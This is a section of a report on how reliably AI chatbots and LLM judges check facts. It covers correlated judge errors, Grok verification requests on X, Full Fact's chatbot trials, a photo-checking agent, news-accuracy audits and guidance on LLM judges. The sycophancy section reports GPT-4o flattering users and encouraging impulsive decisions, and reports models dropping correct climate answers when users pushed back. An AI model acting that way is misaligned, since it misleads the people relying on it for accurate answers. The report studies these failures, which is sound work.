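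Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations within and across model families, using simple classifiers that read the activations of 15 open models. The measured joint error was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Joint error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer gains more from finding an accurate second judge than an unrelated one.

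Checking judges for contradictions can find some of their shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges accept both claims, both are wrong about the false one. Depending on the test, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text verdicts. It can't expose cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

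## Observations of models checking facts in public use

Every day, people ask chatbots whether something they have just seen online is true. The chatbot acts as a judge of correctness, usually with no reference answer and often on a claim more recent than its training data. Researchers who observe this use can't control the claims, the search results or the version of the model, but they see the kinds of claims people actually ask about.

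### Verification requests on X

Users of the social network X can tag Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, under any post and receive a public reply. In the six months after X added this feature in March 2025, the most common message to Grok was "@grok is this true?", according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.7 million English-language requests for fact checks to Grok and Perplexity, a search-based rival, by September 2025, or 7.6% of all messages to the two bots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a higher share for Grok, 17.8%, probably because they defined such requests more broadly and included other languages.

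To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and two fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). The first version of the paper reported a wider gap, 54.5% against 64.0%. With so few posts, a difference of 1.4 points means little. The professionals disagreed on about two posts in five, so even an excellent judge would have scored low on this measure.

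Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and compared its verdicts with Community Notes. Volunteers write these notes to correct misleading posts, and X displays a note only if enough other volunteers rate it helpful. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. X displayed a note on 1.6% of the posts that Grok called true and on 7.0% of those it called false.

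These figures imply that about 800 of the posts had a displayed note and that Grok had called roughly four-fifths of those posts false, in agreement with the note. Over a third of the notes on posts Grok had called true only added context or corrected a detail. Grok and the note therefore contradicted each other on the main claim in about one case in eight.

Grok could rarely have copied the notes. Of the 968 posts in the full sample with a displayed note, only 55 had the note on display before someone first asked Grok. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. Grok and the note writers may still have drawn on the same news reports.

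Agreement is probably higher with the notes than with the fact-checkers because the posts with displayed notes are the clearer cases. X doesn't display a note if volunteers disagree about it, and 84.4% of the posts that users asked about had no note at all. The notes seem fairly reliable. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. However, X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025, so some of the agreement with the notes may be between two models.

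Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model with web search check a sample of the posts. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Models often make the same errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence that Grok was right than agreement with independent people would be. Only 30.4% of Grok's replies named a source or gave a link, so users often had little help in checking its answers themselves.

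### Full Fact's trial with false claims

In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began routinely testing chatbots on claims it was already investigating. It published its first results in August. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models. They asked again after the article appeared. The reporters used their own research to decide which answers were wrong. Some answers cited web pages, including Full Fact's articles, so at least some of the models could search the web.

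Full Fact listed 39 major errors in five months, 33 from before publication and six from after it. Each entry covers one claim, and several models were often wrong about the same one. Counting the models named in the 33 earlier entries gives these totals:

| Model | Claims with a major error before publication |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
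| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions each model answered, so these figures are not error rates. The claims are also not a random sample of what people ask, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. Wack and Warren examined a dataset covering 39 organisations, in which only 8% of verdicts were "true". A chatbot that rejected every claim would therefore do well in such a trial but be useless to the many people on X who doubt accurate posts.

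In 27 of the 33 entries, the question was about an image or video. For example, Grok was asked about footage of a fire close to Glasgow's Central Station and wrongly answered that it showed Tel Aviv under attack by Iranian missiles. A model's stored facts are of limited help with such questions, which depend on where the footage came from. OpenAI objected that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model couldn't open a link, its error was to answer confidently without access to the image or video, rather than to misinterpret it.

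OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test. But by then Full Fact's articles were online for Gemini to find, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered when the claims were new.

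The second round of questions shows how much published evidence can help. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected itself after the fact check appeared. Five of the six errors made after publication repeated earlier mistakes. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which had first attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. In its second answer, Grok dropped the quotation but denied that he was the mayor.

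### Answers that change from day to day

Some of the corrections may have had nothing to do with the fact checks, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Full Fact examined this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its AI Trust Benchmark. Its staff put the same questions to leading models (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) every day for ten weeks. They wrote benchmark answers to 22 questions and marked the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

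Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive topics. But some models presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a few cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

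A test that asks each question once can easily miss errors that a model makes only on some days. A model that is wrong one day in seven will look reliable to six out of seven people who test it on a random day. Repeating the questions reveals the variation but not its cause. The company may have updated the model, the search results may have changed, or the model may have produced different text by chance.

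### An agent checking photographs overnight

Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, had a very different experience with the same kind of material. In November 2026 he collected 82 new photographs from X, some authentic and some fake, and left an AI agent to investigate them overnight. The agent could search the web and follow links. He had built it over about a month and adjusted it on a couple of hundred earlier examples. Caulfield judged the results himself, and he does not name the underlying model in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026).

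He calls the checks brilliant. One photograph supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children, and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not go on sale until June 2005. Another picture showed the actor John Cena in a red dress. The agent traced it to a film-set photograph of him in different clothes, and matched the paper in his hand and the cars behind him in the two images.

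The agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark showing that an image was made or edited with certain AI tools. The picture of the two children had this watermark, so Caulfield could have settled the question in seconds by checking for it. He added this check by hand for a couple of other images. One showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened, and the watermark revealed that someone had made or edited it with AI, though not which part.

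Caulfield writes that the output still needs human validation, but he does not report how many of the 82 contained errors. Even if all 82 checks were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. He also chose which examples to publish.

Caulfield's results are compatible with Full Fact's. Full Fact asked each model one question when few people had investigated the claim. Caulfield's agent could work all night, and many of his photographs were variations on images that fact-checkers had already debunked, in some cases ten years earlier. The available evidence may matter more than the model. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a controlled test in which carefully chosen evidence helped models more than reasoning or built-in search did.

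### Audits of answers about the news

A chatbot's answers show similar weaknesses when people ask it about the news instead of asking it to check a claim. The largest study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The broadcasters' journalists assessed more than 2,700 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

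The EBU and BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. This figure covers all five of the report's criteria, though it is often quoted as the rate at which chatbots get the news wrong. The most common fault was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of answers. Major problems with accuracy affected 20%.

Some questions were hard to answer from memory because the facts had just changed. One was "Who is the pope?" Leo XIV had become pope in May 2025, and the broadcasters tested the models in June and July.

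Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that an earlier BBC study found problems in 51% of answers. Comparing this figure with the later study's is not a good way to measure progress, because the earlier study was smaller and involved only one broadcaster. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* notes that the earlier study also did not compare this rate with how often people make similar mistakes.

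The closest equivalent from 2026 is a test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. As in the EBU study, the overall failure rate is more than twice the rate for accuracy alone. The two tests used different questions and standards, so the higher error rate in 2026 doesn't show that chatbots became less accurate.

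NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has repeatedly audited leading chatbots by asking them about false claims from its database and counting how often they repeat them. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to companies making their chatbots decline fewer questions and letting them search the web, where they also found unreliable pages.

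The size of the increase depends heavily on the month. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time that July, barely more than in August 2024. The combined rate of false claims and non-responses had fallen from 40% to 25% in one month. New claims and updated models can both cause such swings, so two audits a year apart are weak evidence of a trend.

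A more recent test had better results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, used 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Journalists at NPR, the American public radio network, judged the answers using fact checks from NewsGuard. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

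People who don't ask a chatbot will usually search for themselves, so a search engine is a useful comparison. In an experiment described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute had people research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups' knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbots can therefore make many errors and still leave people as well informed as a search engine would.

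### Users' approval as a training signal

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

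OpenAI's usual evaluations had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The company had used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so checking for approval before release was unlikely to reveal a problem that training on approval had caused.

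The explanation fits the finding that people's choices in preference data sometimes favour agreement. But OpenAI changed several things at once and studied the causes afterwards, so it isn't a controlled result. The episode also shows why chatbots are hard to study over time. The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the update, so a study that ran through late April and recorded only the name would have mixed different models.

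Sycophancy can also lead a model to drop a correct verdict. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes UNESCO-backed research in which 15 models gave accurate answers about the climate and then abandoned some of them when a user objected. Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) reports that the models mostly gave way at the first objection, and notes that the researchers published no results for individual models. Illingworth held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only ChatGPT gave way, after he said he was a scientist.

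### What organisations advise

Full Fact advises people who use chatbots to verify claims to look for primary sources as well, and says chatbots can't replace fact-checkers. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* strongly advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story or war image, but accepts that Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall. Caulfield expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising an AI process that handles claims in batches. Both he and Full Fact still want a person to check the result.

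Google's guidance of October 2026 is for developers who use LLM judges to evaluate other models. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

1. Developers should have the judge score the same output several times. Large differences suggest that the scoring instructions are too vague.
2. They should compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance, because raw agreement can make a lenient judge look accurate.
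3. They should use several judges. Each can score a single quality, so that good formatting doesn't raise the mark for accuracy, and at least two different models should assess the same output.

The second part addresses the most serious risk, because a judge can pass the first part and still have a strong bias, as Qwen 3 8B did in the tests by Norman and colleagues.

Google suggests that developers can use agreement between models to spot a decline in quality without immediate human review. Disagreement between two judges is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring because Kohli found that nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. In Full Fact's trial, more than one model was wrong on 17 of the 33 claims, and in most of those cases the models made the same mistake.
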